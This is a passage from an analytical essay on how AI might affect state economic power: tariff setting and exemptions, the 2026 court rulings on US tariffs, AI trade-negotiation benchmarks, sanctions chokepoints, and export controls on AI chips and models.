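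A government negotiating with 60 trade partners at once needs people who understand each economy and remember what their colleagues have offered the others. AI could do much of that preparation. But each partner still has to agree, and a partner with its own AI may become better at finding reasons to refuse.

### Exemptions for individual firms

Exemptions matter most for centralisation because they can single out one firm. A tariff applies to everyone who imports the product, so a leader who raises it to hurt a critic also hurts the critic's competitors, some of whom may support him. If he also controls exemptions case by case, he can exempt the competitors and leave the critic paying the tariff.

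If two companies each import $10 million of the same cheese at a 50 percent duty, each owes $5 million. If the government exempts one of them, the other must raise its prices or bear a cost that its rival no longer has. At a 10 percent duty, the same exemption would be worth only $1 million. High tariffs therefore make the power to exempt more valuable, whether or not the leader cares about the revenue. An exemption that expires every year is even more valuable to the leader, because the company has to stay on good terms to renew it.

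Recent American tariff exemptions have mostly covered types of goods. The temporary global tariff of February 2026 spared critical minerals, medicines, energy products, beef, tomatoes and oranges, among other things, according to Anadolu's *Why Trump’s temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next* (2026). Its successor in July has long annexes listing the exempt products by tariff code, as described in Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026). These lists are public and apply to every importer of the goods, but a code can be so narrow that only two or three companies use it, which lets the government favour them without naming them.

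If a leader used an AI model to decide each firm's exemption separately, they could threaten small companies as well as large ones, because carrying out the threats would no longer take too much work.

The same software could make exemptions fairer. Many of the steel requests failed because of faulty paperwork, which is a problem mainly for companies that can't afford a trade lawyer. A model could point out a missing figure and let the company add it. An auditor could also give the model pairs of requests that differ only in the company's name. Different answers would be strong evidence of favouritism. As with enforcement software, this works only if the auditor has access to the model.

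### The tariffs of April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump announced what he called reciprocal tariffs: at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and more for dozens of them. The Office of the US Trade Representative, which handles trade negotiations for the president, published a formula for the higher rates. Written so that a trade deficit gives a positive number, it is

tariff = (*m* − *x*) / (ε × φ × *m*)

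Here *m* is what the United States imports from a country and *x* is what it exports there. φ is the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices, and ε is how strongly imports fall when those prices rise. A tariff raises import prices by φ times its rate, so imports fall by ε × φ times the rate. The formula gives the rate at which imports would fall by the size of the deficit, assuming exports stay the same.

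The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports. The administration then halved the result. With imports of 100 and exports of 60, the deficit is 40 percent of imports, and half of that gives a tariff of 20 percent. With exports of 90, the same steps give 5 percent, so the 10 percent minimum applies. For China, imports of about $439 billion and exports of about $144 billion in 2024 give a deficit of 67 percent of imports, and half of that is the 34 percent tariff that Trump announced.

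Economists objected that trade between two countries need not balance, since a country may sell coffee to the United States and buy machines elsewhere. Two economists at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also argued that φ should have been about 0.95, because importers pay nearly all of a tariff. In the worked case, that would cut the rate from 20 percent to about 5 percent, below the minimum.

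Many people suspected that a chatbot had produced the formula. Within a day of the announcement, social media users had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an easy way to set tariffs that would balance trade, and had received much the same answer. Officials could therefore have got the formula from a chatbot, but the similarity doesn't show that they did. Dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest method possible, and the chatbots were trained on the same kinds of writing on trade that officials read. The Washington Post reported that Trump had picked the formula himself from several options and that it resembled earlier work by his adviser Peter Navarro.

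Suppose someone initially thought it 20 percent likely that officials had asked a chatbot. Suppose also that a chatbot would suggest this formula 80 percent of the time, and that an official in a hurry would come up with it 40 percent of the time without one. Seeing the formula should raise the initial estimate only to about 33 percent (0.16 / 0.48). Settling the question would require the chat itself or testimony about it.

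The president needed few people to set and change the tariffs, which matters more here than where the formula came from. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), he raised the rate on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent less than a week after imposing the tariffs, and to 125 percent the next day. An earlier tariff brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. He later exempted beef, fruit, coffee, tea and some fertilisers by order. He acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which required him to declare a national emergency but not to wait for any department to investigate.

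The tariff rates could be calculated in a spreadsheet. Control over tariffs had become highly centralised without advanced AI because the president claimed that a statute let him impose them without anyone's prior approval. Better software might have improved the estimate of φ, the pass-through from tariffs to import prices, but it would hardly have increased his control over the decision.

### The ruling against the emergency tariffs

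On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during an emergency, does not authorise tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government conceded that a president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so its case depended on the wording of the Act.

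He gave several reasons. The clause lists many powers, such as blocking and prohibiting transactions, but not imposing duties. When Congress has delegated tariff powers in other statutes, it has done so explicitly and with limits. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The clause also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

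Six justices agreed on the result but not on all of the reasoning. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

The ruling limits any president who relies on IEEPA, whatever software he uses. But by then the reciprocal tariffs had been in force for more than ten months, and the government had collected about $166 billion under the Act, including the earlier tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. Customs built an automated system to return the money. By late October it had validated refund claims for about 44 million entries, worth nearly $138 billion, the National Law Review reported, though validation comes before payment.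 Ordinary automation therefore got through most of the cases in about six months, without needing a model that could reason about an individual business.

The hard part was legal, because the government maintained that it could not reopen settled duties without a court order. Customs treats a duty as settled once it has made a final calculation and the time for objections has passed. In July a trade court judge gave that order for the importers in about 3,700 pending cases, according to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* (2026). The government is also appealing against a wider order that covers importers who never sued, arguing that the court can only help companies that are parties to a case before it. If the government wins, a small importer who could not afford a lawsuit may lose money that a larger competitor gets back.

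### What replaced them

Hours after the Supreme Court ruled, the president imposed a 10 percent tariff on most imports under a different law, Section 122 of the *Trade Act of 1974*. Section 122 allows tariffs of up to 15 percent to address "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits, but only for 150 days unless Congress extends them. Congress did not extend the tariff, and it expired on 24 July. The same day, the administration imposed tariffs on 60 economies under Section 301 of the same Act, which deals with unfair foreign trade practices. The administration said those economies had failed to ban imports made with forced labour, or to enforce such bans.

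The president then turned to Section 338 of the *Tariff Act of 1930*, which no president had used before. It permits tariffs of up to 50 percent on countries that discriminate against American commerce. He used it to set the August duties on Canadian goods at 50 percent, citing Canada's treatment of American dairy products, alcohol and cars. Canada retaliated in September. The United States then banned nearly $1 billion of Canadian products, according to KSAT's *A New Jersey food importer files a lawsuit challenging Trump's 50% tariffs* (2026).

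| Law | What the government must show | Limit | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Foreign threat and national emergency | No tariffs at all | Struck down in February, refunds under way |
| Section 122 | Balance-of-payments deficit | 15 percent, 150 days | Expired in July, appeal pending |
| Section 301 | Unfair practice, after an investigation | No fixed rate | In force, under challenge in the trade court |
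| Section 338 | Discrimination against American commerce | 50 percent | In force, under challenge in the trade court |

The trade court ruled in May that the Section 122 tariff was unlawful because the deficits the administration cited were not the kind Congress had meant. The Federal Circuit then suspended the ruling, which it said "may be incorrect", Mondaq reported. The tariff has expired, but importers' refunds still depend on the appeal. *States Tell Fed. Circ. Downstream Tariff Costs Grant Standing* (McLoone, 2026) reports that 24 states were trying in early December to revive their own claims before the Federal Circuit.

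Three trade court judges heard the Section 301 case on 30 September. Three weeks later, Tillman wrote in *Food importer sues Trump admin over 50% tariffs on Canadian goods* that they were likely to rule within weeks. The importer suing over the Canadian tariffs is Gellert Global Group, which imports Canadian cheese. Its lawyers say that Congress replaced Section 338 with newer laws, and that a flat 50 percent tariff exceeds what the section allows to offset the harm from discrimination. Former American trade officials supported Gellert's challenge in November (McLoone, 2026, *Ex-US Trade Officials Support Axing Trump's Canada Tariffs*).

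The court narrowed the president's tariff power but did not end tariffs. Under IEEPA, he had raised a tariff from 34 to 125 percent within days. The Section 301 tariffs are 10 or 12.5 percent, mostly added to existing duties. *New U.S. Tariffs Replace Expiring Section 122 Tariffs* (Glick, 2026) describes them as more established and legally limited than the emergency tariffs.

AI is more relevant to these replacements than it was to the tariffs of April 2025. Section 301 requires an investigation and public comment, which is a lot of work for 60 economies. If AI can gather the evidence, answer the comments and draft 60 sets of findings in a week, the procedure may no longer slow a president down. Faster drafting would still not answer the challengers' argument that Section 301 doesn't permit such broad tariffs for the stated reason.

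Section 338 requires no prior investigation or public participation, as MLT Aikins' *U.S. Importer Challenges Section 338 Tariffs On Canadian Goods* (2026) notes. A president who can choose among statutes will often prefer the one with the least procedure, and then has little use for AI that makes procedure easier.

### TradeWar

Tariffs are something a government can impose alone. For an agreement it must persuade another government, and two benchmarks published in 2026 test some of the skills involved. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems.)

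*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six invented countries that trade with each other for five years. Once a year, an AI agent for each country can invite a partner to negotiate, exchange offers and decide whether to sign. Each agent sees its own country's shortages and targets but not those of the others, so it has to guess how badly they want a deal. The simulation converts signed terms into tariffs or shares of a country's imports, rejects any that are impossible, and calculates how much trade takes place each quarter.

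A trade deal between two countries affects other countries. Suppose a country buys its cobalt from three suppliers in shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and promises the third supplier 40 percent. The other two must divide the remaining 60 percent in their old proportions, so they get 37.5 and 22.5 percent. A valid deal can also deliver less than it promised. If an exporter can produce 100 units and has signed deals for 80 and 70, two buyers with equal priority get about 53 and 47 units.

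The final score combines economic growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and whether the country met its trade targets. Five kinds of agent played 100 games, with one kind running three countries and another running the other three. One agent acted at random and one followed simple rules. The other three used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini. PromptLLM was told to reason step by step, and MemoryLLM could also look back at earlier talks in the same game. TACTIC, the researchers' own design, added profiles of its opponents, a planning step and a review of how past deals turned out.

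| Agent | Proposals accepted (%) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 38.4 |
| Rule-based | 35 | 46.9 |
| PromptLLM | 75 | 57.1 |
| MemoryLLM | 80 | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85 | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the rate of agreement is a poor guide to the value of the deals. The table supports this only partly, because both columns rank the five agents in the same order. But the score doesn't rise in proportion to the agreement rate. It is about 10 points higher at 75 percent agreement than at 35, and nearly 12 points higher at 85 percent than at 75.

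Over 20 consecutive games against PromptLLM, TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that kept no memory between games ended at 65.2. The language model stayed the same, so the gain came from notes about which deals had worked. A trade ministry's AI system could keep similar notes, which would still be available after an experienced negotiator retired.

None of this shows how AI would do against real negotiators. No human played. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the scores also say little about what current models could do. The researchers designed both the game and the agent that won it, and they acknowledge that one may suit the other. Most importantly for dominance, every signed deal in the simulation takes effect automatically. A real government can sign and then delay, or lose an election, or find that its parliament won't approve the deal. (Experiments on bargaining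 itself, including some with people, belong to the study of diplomacy.)

### TradeVerse

*TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) instead uses real records from the published minutes of World Trade Organization (WTO) committees, where members can raise concerns about each other's trade rules. It collects 1,170 such concerns from 1995 to 2026. In one, China complained in 2023 that Türkiye had sharply raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Türkiye at first just thanked China for its interest, but at the next meeting it defended the tariff as protection for a young industry.

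Six language models, among them GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did three tasks with these records. In the first, they had to identify which chapters of the Harmonized System a dispute was about. GLM-5.2 did best, with a precision of 61 percent (the share of its answers that were right) and a recall of 71 percent (the share of the right answers that it found). Four of the six models clearly listed too many chapters. This is weak evidence about customs work, because the models read diplomats' speeches rather than product descriptions. Importers also need a far more exact code than a chapter.

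In the second task, the researchers hid all the country names, and the models had to identify the country answering the complaint. They were right 81 to 93 percent of the time. The minutes are public, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would make the task easier. All six models did better with Western countries. GPT-OSS-120B was right 92 percent of the time for Western members and 75 percent for others. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers left out the European Union, which answers more complaints than any other member. Banerjee and Dasgupta suggest that the models' training data may contain more Western text. If so, an AI adviser would have less information about the positions of poorer countries. That might help those countries a little, since their opponents would find them harder to predict.

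The third task was to write the country's last statement in the dispute. The models wrote fluent, suitably diplomatic text that included little of the real statement's specific content. Five of the six did better when they could read records of the earlier meetings. The scores measure how closely a model's text matches what the country really said, but a different statement might have been more likely to win the dispute. The study also gives no scores for human experts on any of the tasks.

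The records may be more informative about AI than the scores. The average concern lasted two and a half years and the longest about twenty, but little of that time went into drafting, since the real closing statements averaged only 167 words. Governments spent most of it waiting for other governments to change their rules or for the next meeting, and a faster drafter would not have shortened those waits.

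### Help for smaller states

AI tools could help most in preparing for trade negotiations, and poorer governments have more to gain from this help. The UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific offers an online tool, the Trade Intelligence and Negotiation Adviser (TINA), that helps negotiators analyse trade and tariff data before talks. El Salvador has used AI in assessing trade deals. The Harmonized System has more than 5,000 product codes at the level that countries share, so comparing tariffs across 20 partners involves over 100,000 combinations. A large ministry has specialists who already know which combinations matter, but one with a dozen officials may have to guess or rely on the other side's figures.

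The American tariffs of July 2026 illustrate what such a tool could be worth. According to Glick, countries that had committed to banning imports made with forced labour got a rate of 10 percent, and most others got 12.5 percent. On $2 billion of exports a year, the difference is $50 million in duties. A good tool could calculate that difference for a small country, compare it with the cost of enforcing a ban, and list which of the country's products are exempt anyway. This would help the country choose between the two rates, but would give it no more power to get a rate below 10 percent.

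Shared tools could therefore spread the ability to prepare for a negotiation much more than the ability to win one. Even the gains in preparation may not last if large states use stronger models and give them customs records and intelligence that other states lack. The effect of shared tools is also hard to measure, because researchers would have to compare the deals of governments that used a tool with those of similar governments that did not, and there are few trade deals to compare.

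Canada is a useful case because it already had enough analysts. AI might have helped it choose which American goods to tax in response to US tariffs, such as those that Canadians could easily buy elsewhere, but Canada would have depended just as much on the American market.

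## Sanctions, export controls and one state's leverage over others

Most countries depend on the American market much less than Canada does, so they can respond to an American tariff by selling elsewhere. Sanctions and export controls are often harder to escape because they cut off something the target needs, such as dollar payments or rare earths. AI could help states use this power more precisely, and AI itself is becoming something they can withhold. It might also make one economy so much larger than the rest that its government could dominate other states.

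### Chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this use of economic ties weaponized interdependence. In their theory, global traffic such as payments tends to pass through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub gains two advantages. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as the panopticon effect, which lets the state watch the traffic, and the chokepoint effect, which lets it deny others access.

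AI probably adds more to the panopticon effect than to the power to deny access. A government can collect far more payment records than its analysts have time to read, so software that reads all of them makes the hub more valuable. A rival could buy the same software but would not have the records. Denying access takes much less analysis, since a short order to the banks may be enough.

Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, an article in Foreign Affairs, sets three tests for a true chokepoint. One country or a group of close allies must control nearly the whole market. The target must have no substitute in the short term. And the controlling country must be able to hurt the target much more than it hurts itself. His figures show how few markets pass the first two tests:

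| Market | Share | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Currency trading | The dollar is part of nearly 90 percent of transactions | Very hard to find, because so many others use dollars |
| AI chips | Nvidia, an American company, has over 85 percent | Hard to develop |
| Refined rare earths | China has about 90 percent | Slow, since a new mine typically takes nine years |
| Medical masks in early 2020 | China supplied about three-quarters of American imports | Easy, since American factories quadrupled N95 output within a year |
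| Imports of all goods | The United States buys about 13 percent of the world total | Easy for most exporters |

The last row helps explain why tariffs often fail to coerce. Brazil and China sold much less to the United States in 2025 but set records for their total exports. Canada can't switch markets so easily, but high tariffs on its oil and car parts would also hurt Americans. The administration exempted most Canadian goods, and the average rate was only 3.1 percent by December 2025.

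Rare earths easily pass the third test. In 2024, China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them and the magnets made from them. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion. That figure depends heavily on how fast factories could find alternatives, but even if it were ten times too high, the American loss would be more than 17 times what China earned from these exports.

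China used this leverage in April 2025, when it answered new American tariffs with export controls on rare earths. Ford temporarily closed a factory for lack of magnets, and the administration agreed to reduce tariffs if China suspended the controls. Some months later the Commerce Department tightened its own export rules, and China announced a much wider plan covering products that contain its rare earths. The United States withdrew its rules and began to allow more sales of advanced Nvidia chips. Farrell and Newman wrote in *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, that Americans were discovering what it was like to have their own methods used against them.

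In May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips and China had 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. This lead in AI hardware did not give the United States dominance over China, which controlled the supply of magnets.

### A sanction step by step

Before choosing targets, a government has to decide what its sanctions are for. Fishman distinguishes sanctions that express disapproval from those that weaken an adversary and those that try to change its behaviour. These aims can require opposite policies. The United States might try to deter an invasion of Taiwan by selling China as much technology as possible, so that China would have more to lose if the sales stopped. If it wanted to make an invasion less likely to succeed, it would stop the sales now. AI could estimate the effects of both policies, but the choice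 depends on which risk leaders prefer to take.

In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, an AI company whose founder had worked at Google, over alleged theft of trade secrets. It also sanctioned a venture capital firm that had funded the company and three related entities, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). AI could help governments choose sanctions targets by searching court files, company registers and investment records for more such links, in many languages at once. But weak links can look convincing when software finds thousands of them, and even a strong link can weaken, as when a court partially overturned the founder's conviction in August.

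The US Treasury's 50 percent rule extends sanctions to any company at least half owned by sanctioned people, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. If a sanctioned person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule covers both. Software can trace such chains much faster than a bank's staff. But if the owner sells 1 percent of A to an unsanctioned cousin, the rule stops covering either company. AI can also help the owner prepare that sale, and no register will show whether the cousin has privately promised to follow the owner's instructions.

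Suppose officials take 60 days to find and sanction a shell company (one that exists mainly to hide its owner), and the evader then needs 10 days to replace it. The evader can trade on 60 of every 70 days, or about 86 percent of the time. If AI cuts the officials' search to 10 days, that share falls to 50 percent. If AI also cuts the replacement time to 2 days, the share rises again to about 83 percent. An evader who sets up the next company in advance can trade without interruption.

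A state using economic pressure needs to know how much a measure will hurt the target, its own economy and its allies. AI could help officials trace a component through layers of suppliers they have never heard of, but it would help less in predicting how a government will respond. Before the 2026 war with Iran, analysts assumed that closing the Strait of Hormuz would require many sea mines and would stop Iran's own oil exports. Instead, Iran hit a few ships with cheap drones and missiles, and other countries' tankers stayed away while its own passed freely. An AI model that relied on the same assumptions would probably have made the same mistake.

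Banks and manufacturers do much of the monitoring that sanctions and export controls require. Fishman notes that even symbolic sanctions can drive banks out of developing countries. If AI made screening cheaper and more accurate, banks might be able to keep their honest customers there. But they may still turn those customers away if they expect to be fined for approving a prohibited payment and not for refusing a legitimate one.

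Sanctions evaders can use AI to forge invoices and invent plausible business histories. They can also send small test payments through many banks to learn which payments get through. The sanctioning state's best advantage is access to records from several banks at once, which an evader can't easily see or alter. AI should therefore help that state most where it controls the hub that payments pass through, and least where it relies on documents the evader wrote.

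Fishman warns against raising pressure gradually, because the target starts finding new suppliers as soon as the first measure takes effect. One leading Russian university offers a master's degree in sanctions evasion. AI could let officials sanction a whole network in a week and close the gaps that appear the next week, but it would not make their own voters more willing to accept higher prices. In March 2026, for example, the United States lifted sanctions on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil to bring down prices during its war with Iran.

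Gurney and colleagues have tried to automate some of the work of designing pressure campaigns. In their model, a state puts pressure on another country's companies, citizens and officials so that they push for the policy it wants. The target country's government at first passes the pressure on (the "permissive" mode), but resists once the target detects the pressure and identifies its source (the "contested" mode). A program searches combinations of design choices, such as who bears the cost and how visible the pressure is. The researchers simulated 972 combinations and had language models turn such designs into draft policies.

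The researchers assumed how a target behaves in each mode and did not estimate it from past cases, so a high score means only that a policy works in their model. The study is better evidence that AI can generate many options with little effort than that those options would work in practice. Even within the model, a target with good AI of its own might detect the pressure earlier, which would shorten the phase in which the sender gains most.

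### How often pressure achieves its aims

Economic pressure has no simple success rate. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026), a Center for a New American Security study, compares 20 American cases on 11 criteria commonly associated with success. The cases include old embargoes, modern sanctions, attempts to deny technology and coercion through trade. Kilcrease chose them partly because they varied in effectiveness, so the share that succeeded is not a reliable estimate of how likely the next sanction is to work.

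Researchers also disagree about what to count as success. Gurney and colleagues cite the political scientist David Baldwin, who argued that full compliance almost never happens and that governments should compare sanctions with their other options. A sanction that wins a small concession could still be better than a war or a protest letter. Gurney and colleagues also cite Daniel Drezner, who argued that governments impose sanctions so often, despite their poor record, because hostile relations give them a reason to do so whatever the chance of success.

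Sanctions and export controls can do heavy damage without achieving their political aim. In 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips and other parts, and within weeks ZTE had stopped most of its business. The company survived because Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump to relent. Better targeting could hardly have increased the pressure on ZTE. In early 2022 the Biden administration threatened Russia with severe consequences if it invaded Ukraine, and Russia invaded anyway. AI might have estimated those consequences more accurately, but it is hard to know whether Vladimir Putin would have believed the estimate or cared.

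Kilcrease writes that the United States now runs so many pressure campaigns that policymakers struggle to give each one enough time and resources. She recommends that they decide in advance what would count as failure and review every campaign each year. AI could do much of the work in these reviews. But governments also leave failed sanctions in place because lifting them looks weak, and a well-written review may not change that.

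Fishman starts his analysis with individual chokepoints, whereas Kilcrease considers the overall balance of economic power more important. If she is right, AI would have to change the size or structure of whole economies to give one country much more leverage than it has today.

### How a head start could grow

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have argued that advanced AI could shift the balance of national power through the economy, and not only through weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a simple growth model in which this happens. Let the follower's economy at time *t* have size

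e^(*t*ⁿ)

and let the leader's have size

e^((*t* + *c*)ⁿ).

Here *c* is the leader's head start, and *n* determines whether growth speeds up. The two countries follow the same path, but the leader is further along it.

If *n* is 1, both economies grow at a constant percentage rate and the leader is always e^*c* times larger. With *c* = 1, that is about 2.7 times. If *n* is 2, the growth rate itself keeps rising. The leader's size divided by the follower's is then e^((*t* + 1)² − *t*²), which simplifies to e^(2*t* + 1):

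| Time | Follower | Leader | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 |
| 2 | 55 | 8,103 | 148 |

The head start never gets longer, but it becomes worth more because the leader spends it growing faster than the follower has yet managed.

The large ratios require extraordinary growth, with the leader's economy expanding almost 3,000-fold between times 0 and 2. They also require a head start that is long relative to the speed of growth. If *c* is 0.1 instead of 1, the leader is only 1.2 times larger at time 1 and 1.5 times larger at time 2. It would not be 20 times larger until about time 15, when the formula makes its economy roughly 10⁹⁹ times its original size. That is impossible, so in this version growth would have to slow long before the gap became that large.

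For *n* to stay above 1, growth has to keep accelerating, not just jump once to a higher rate, because two countries growing at the same constant rate keep the same ratio. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives good reasons to take the jump seriously. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year, but the total thinking work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI does about as much of this work as humans do, total research effort could grow very rapidly.

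Continued acceleration also needs a feedback loop in which AI improves the production of chips, electricity and robots, the extra output runs more AI, and each round raises the growth rate again. Research effort must grow at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find, and slow tasks must not hold back everything else. The paper expects less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A mine that takes nine years to open would be a similar obstacle, unless AI and robots could shorten that time.

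The model also treats the economies as separate. In practice, the follower could buy or copy the leader's AI, and either would reduce the gap. To keep the gap, the leader would have to restrict access, which might lose it sales and allies.

If a leader's economy did become 20 times larger than all others combined, it would produce about 95 percent of the world's output. Losing access to its market could be far worse than losing access to the American market is today. But the follower's economy is still growing in the model. The follower could refuse the leader's terms and live on its own production, as long as it had not come to depend on the leader's machines, medicines or AI. Greater size would therefore make dominance much more likely but would not guarantee it.

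Segal, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks countries outside the United States and China might never catch up if AI can rapidly improve itself and developing it still takes huge amounts of money and energy. He treats this as one possible future and notes that some AI researchers doubt that systems far beyond human ability are coming soon.

### Chips and models as leverage

Governments can try to make a rival fall further behind by restricting its supply of AI chips. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said American export controls should preserve "as large of a lead as possible". In *Edward Fishman on the evolution of economic statecraft* (Folkman, 2026), Fishman called the controls on China a major change. He said a country could escape earlier sanctions by changing its behaviour, whereas these controls aimed to remake the economic relationship and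 might be permanent.

Some officials would rather keep China dependent on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting it "addicted" to them. This dependence could give a later president more leverage over China, but until then China could use the chips to develop its own AI.

Cutting off chip supplies works slowly because the target keeps the chips it already has, while a company that runs its model on its own computers can end access in an evening. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular leading AI model.

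The government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that could give users help with cyberattacks. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor weaknesses that other public models could find, according to Sharma in *Why US has restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*.

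The order shows what an attempt to coerce a foreign government could look like, although that was not its purpose. It would have been a poor attempt by Fishman's tests. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to separate customers by nationality, and foreigners could still use its other models and those of its competitors. A government could make a future cut-off more selective by requiring companies to verify their customers, and more harmful by covering every strong American model at once.

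Even this short interruption alarmed Europeans. France's research minister warned that a "kill switch" threatened work in mathematics and other sciences, and the episode strengthened calls for European models, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). A tax authority that had replaced most of its staff with a model could not wait three weeks for it to return, as a laboratory can, so this form of leverage will grow as governments hand over more of their work. Segal adds that AI companies could themselves cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

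### The order against DeepSeek

States can also refuse a rival's AI, to avoid depending on it or exposing their data. On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order barring civilian agencies from buying products from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. Agencies must also remove from their systems any DeepSeek products and other companies' tools built on its models. The order does not cover national security systems, and agencies can apply for exceptions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

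The department mainly feared that the panopticon effect would work in China's favour. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has wide access to companies' systems, so prompts from American officials could give China intelligence about the United States. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the department also warned of possible malware in the models. The order also covers vendors that run a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model on American computers, although the concern about servers is weaker in that case.

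China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and demanded that the United States revoke it. It also asked the Americans to use the AI dialogue the two governments had agreed to hold. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) described the order as covering AI from Chinese companies in general, but its actual scope is much narrower. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that caused substantive harm to China, wording that left it free to do nothing.

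The mild response makes sense because the order probably did DeepSeek little harm. It applied to 102 agencies, but there was no public evidence that any of them had been using DeepSeek, according to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department and the Navy had already banned it from their devices. The order also doesn't stop a ministry in Brazil or Indonesia from using DeepSeek's models.

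### Copying, substitutes and overuse

A lead in AI gives a state less leverage if others catch up quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, estimated in 2026 that open models were only months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so its developer can't withdraw it later. A country that lost access to Claude could switch to an open model and accept somewhat worse results.

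Developers can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, ExecutiveGov reported. If the accusation is right, selling access to a model also helps rivals build a substitute for it.

But countries with similar models can still differ in how much work they can do with them. By Segal's figures for each country's share of computing power, the United States could run about five times as many copies of a given model as China could. That would matter a great deal for work that governments can divide among many copies, such as reading payment records or drafting regulations. Chips are therefore probably a stronger chokepoint than models, at least until China can make enough good chips.

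Targets also build substitutes for other chokepoints. After the United States restricted Russian firms' access to its financial system in 2014, China concluded that it might be next. In 2015 it launched its own payment system, which now connects about 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries. The system is far from replacing the dollar, but it could support much of China's trade in an emergency. The United States could weaken China's leverage in the same way, by building just enough rare-earth capacity elsewhere that it could expand production in a crisis.

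AI could worsen the overuse of sanctions. Fishman writes that every American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of the one before. If that trend continues while AI removes much of the labour involved, a president could sanction thousands of people and companies that officials once had no time to pursue. Each sanction would give somebody another reason to avoid the dollar or American technology.

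If AI makes sanctions easier to impose, it could also centralise power at home. American law already lets a president impose them for almost any reason. In the year before Fishman wrote, Trump had used them against a Brazilian supreme court judge, Colombia's president and judges of the International Criminal Court. It takes few officials to sanction a famous judge. AI could let a president use just as few to sanction hundreds of obscure judges, along with the companies that employ their relatives.

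Sanctions do less damage to the sender's own position when allies join in. After the G7 countries froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments rose over the next three years, because the euro, pound and yen seemed just as risky. A president who acts alone makes the dollar look riskier than those currencies. American cloud companies, which hold over 70 percent of the world market, face a similar problem. European governments are already paying for alternatives, although the United States has not yet used this dominance against them.

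Fishman told Folkman that countries can't have economic security, close economic ties and geopolitical rivalry all at once, and he expects them to give up some of their economic ties. A race for AI would intensify the rivalry. Countries might then spend heavily on their own chips, models and payment systems, even if these were worse and more expensive than foreign ones. That would leave a state with the best AI fewer chokepoints to use it on.

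## Diplomacy and negotiation

A state that cuts another off from dollars or chips usually wants something in return for restoring access, and diplomats negotiate the terms. They also report on the country where they serve, analyse what its government is likely to do, draft texts, persuade officials and the public, and maintain the trust of people they will deal with again. AI already helps with reporting, analysis and drafting. Whether it could give one state dominance through diplomacy depends mostly on how well it can persuade and bargain. The evidence on both comes from games, simulations and online experiments.

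### What foreign ministries use AI for

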